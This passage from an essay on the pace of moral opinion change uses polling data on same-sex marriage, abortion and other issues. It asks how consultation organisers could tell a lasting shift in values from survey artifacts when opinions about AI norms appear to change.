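Marijuana is harder to classify. Support for legalising it rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, and Hout finds about as much change within cohorts as between them. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on the same question and concluded that cohort replacement had been the main cause in recent years. The periods differ, but part of the conflict may arise because φ in their test would miss a rise in support that was similar at all ages, which cohort comparisons would detect.

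### Slow and steady, with exceptions

Smith examined 137 trends in the American General Social Survey, covering 15 years on average. About a third showed no significant change. Opinions that moved steadily shifted by an average of 1.1 points a year, and only 6% of those trends were faster than 2.5 points a year. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, a comparison of several countries, also found that most of the opinions it tracked hardly moved.

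Smith then looked at the 36 largest jumps, out of about 2,600 intervals of one or two years. Events explained 14 of them, many in foreign policy. Confidence in the military, for instance, rose by 27 points in the year of the 1991 Gulf War. Another ten came from changes in survey method, mostly question order, and two more from a mix of events and method. So even in a survey whose designers try hard to keep everything the same, up to a third of the biggest jumps were at least partly artifacts. The proportion is probably higher in consultations where the platform and wording change more freely.

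Most of these questions are about old subjects on which adults have had years to form a view. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that people may update more on new issues, such as vaccines during the pandemic. Norms for AI systems are also new, so the limits given above for how fast opinion changes may be too strict for them. Still, a six-point rise in a year would be more than five times the typical pace, and organisers would probably need a good explanation for it.

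### Same-sex marriage and abortion

The rise in support for same-sex marriage is probably the best-documented large moral change in American polling. Gallup found 27% support for legal recognition in 1996 and 71% in 2022, a rise of 44 points, or about 1.7 points a year. Even at that rapid pace, a six-point change would have taken about three and a half years.

Cohort replacement at Davis's average rate would account for about 20 of the 44 points, which means many people must also have changed their minds. This is consistent with Hout's measures of change within and between cohorts, which are almost equal for this question, and with the panels, which showed people updating their views. On the related question of whether sex between two people of the same sex is wrong, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about 30 points within cohorts between 1990 and 2018.

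Abortion has been politically contested for just as long, but public opinion on it has changed much less. It ranks 237th among Hout's 283 measures for total change. The table gives Gallup's figures for both issues.

| Question | Early reading | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% | 65% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | about 40% (2001) | 71% | 62% |
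| Abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances | 38% (1996) | 53% | 48% |

Opinion on abortion has tended to shift and then shift back. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* describes a conservative shift in the 1980s, a more liberal period in the 1990s, another conservative turn around 2000 and then a slow liberal drift. Generations differ little in their views on abortion, so the replacement of older people by young adults has had little effect on overall opinion.

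Support for same-sex marriage has fallen by six points since 2023. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that most of the fall is among Republicans, 37% of whom now support it, while Democrats and independents have hardly changed. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 4 points. If the earlier poll had the same, the margin for the change is 5.7 points, which the fall barely exceeds. Measuring from the highest reading also exaggerates the fall a little. But support was already down to 69% in 2024, according to Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, which makes the decline more convincing than a single low reading would be.

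### Why some opinions move further

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, propose that concerns about harm, fairness and liberty drive changes in moral norms. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* sets out the reasoning. People keep hearing arguments about moral issues in daily life. Liberals and conservatives both accept that harm, fairness and liberty matter, while appeals to purity, loyalty or authority carry weight mainly with conservatives. On a given issue, one position is usually easier to defend with the arguments that everyone accepts. Even if the arguments themselves don't change, that position wins converts on both sides, and it gains faster when its advantage is larger.

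In American data, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues found that a position's long-term success was strongly related to this advantage. According to Stockholm University's description of research on 74 issues, people defend same-sex marriage on grounds of fairness and oppose it on grounds of authority and purity. Euthanasia and a ban on pornography have powerful arguments on both sides, and opinion on them has moved more slowly. Abortion also seems to fit the finding, since one side appeals to harm to the fetus and the other to women's freedom. Extramarital sex seems to fit too, since infidelity usually hurts someone and the share of Americans who called it always wrong rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018.

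Such explanations are easy to find once the trend is known. So Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, made forecasts for the next General Social Survey before its results came out, and used a forecast of no change as the benchmark. The pandemic forced that round online, and the change of method could have made the forecasts look more or less accurate than they were. They also made forecasts up to 2030, which may be a fairer test.

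The theory does not easily explain the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage. The fairness argument is no weaker than it was in 2022, so something else must have caused the fall, perhaps party politics. At best, the theory predicts the direction of opinion over decades, not from one survey round to the next.

It predicts little change in the invented consultation. The statement about legal requests weighs a user's liberty against harm to that user, so both sides have arguments that nearly everyone accepts. A norm that rests mainly on deference to authority, such as that a chatbot should never criticise a religious leader, should lose support faster.

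### Signs of a lasting change, and how they mislead

Organisers can use the definition of value change to decide what to look for. A lasting change should still be there in a third round. If people give a consideration more weight, their answers should shift on several questions where it matters, and other surveys should find the same shift. A society-wide change should appear in most groups, and people should begin to act on it. Support for same-sex marriage showed all of these signs as it rose, but each sign can mislead.

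**Persistence.** Of the questions Kiley and Vaisey tested, confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ, their measure of whether changes in answers persist. It reached 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first two interviews, but only 0.57 in a later panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. People were judging a different government by the same expectations. Answers to a question about "AI" could show persistent change for the same reason after a new kind of product appears. Artifacts such as wording effects can also persist.

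**Coherence across related questions**

Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2026, acceptance of birth control fell from 92% to 83% and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58%. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations also fell in that period. Americans may have become more restrictive in general, but a change in who answers the poll, or in how readily people call anything wrong, would also lower all these figures.

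Real change can move answers to related questions in opposite directions. Americans became more tolerant of premarital sex and less tolerant of extramarital sex, and an organiser who expected answers to every question about sex to move the same way would have dismissed both trends. Answers to closely related questions can also diverge for a while. Gallup (2026) shows that moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023, while support for same-sex marriage did not change.

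Two surveys can agree on a change while disagreeing about the level, as with the polls on data centres. But their agreement doesn't show that values caused the change. A second survey protects against faults in the first, but not against changes in meaning or belief that affect respondents to both. For example, Pew and Ipsos both found a jump in worry about AI between 2022 and 2023, but this may only mean that people had begun to picture chatbots when asked about AI.

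The number of groups that shift doesn't by itself show whether a change is real, because a mode effect can move nearly every group at once and a real change can be confined to one. Smith reports that approval of legal abortion rose by 6 to 8 points on six questions within a year of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US Supreme Court ruling that legalised abortion nationwide. The rise occurred only among the 85% of people who had heard of the ruling, which makes it more credible, because a fault in the survey would also have affected those who hadn't.

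Groups defined by opinion need more care, because people move between them. If supporters of same-sex marriage stop calling themselves Republicans, support among Republicans will fall even though nobody has changed their mind about marriage. Such switching can't explain the fall in the national figure, but it could exaggerate the divide between the parties.

**Behaviour.** Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report more than 800,000 married same-sex couples in the United States by 2025. This is strong evidence that society changed, but it doesn't reliably show when values changed, because couples in most states couldn't marry until a court or legislature allowed it. The number of couples could also keep growing while public support falls. Behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to values, as newspaper reading did when people went online. If more users switch off a chatbot's warnings, they may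 care more about their freedom, or the warnings may have become more annoying.

Slowness is not on this list because real changes are sometimes sudden. In May 2022, the month a draft of the Supreme Court decision overturning *Roe* leaked, Gallup found that 53% favoured legal abortion in all or most circumstances, the first majority in the question's history. Gallup reports that opinion has stayed almost evenly divided since then, after 25 years in which majorities wanted abortion to be legal in few or no circumstances. The General Social Survey also recorded its most pro-choice year in 2022, although a change in survey mode may have affected that result.

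This shift has lasted four years, but it is less clear whether people's values changed. Some people may have given women's freedom more weight. Others may have changed their beliefs after learning what a ban involves, or begun to take the question to mean something different because it made them think of medical emergencies.

Other jumps looked as impressive but faded. Support for more military spending rose sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iran hostage crisis, reached 60% in 1980, and was back at its 1978 level by 1982. Gallup (2026) lists 34% support for legal abortion in all or most circumstances in August 1997, 41% that November and 39% the following January. An organiser who had seen only the August and November polls could not have told from them whether the seven-point rise, which was larger than the one in the invented consultation, would last.
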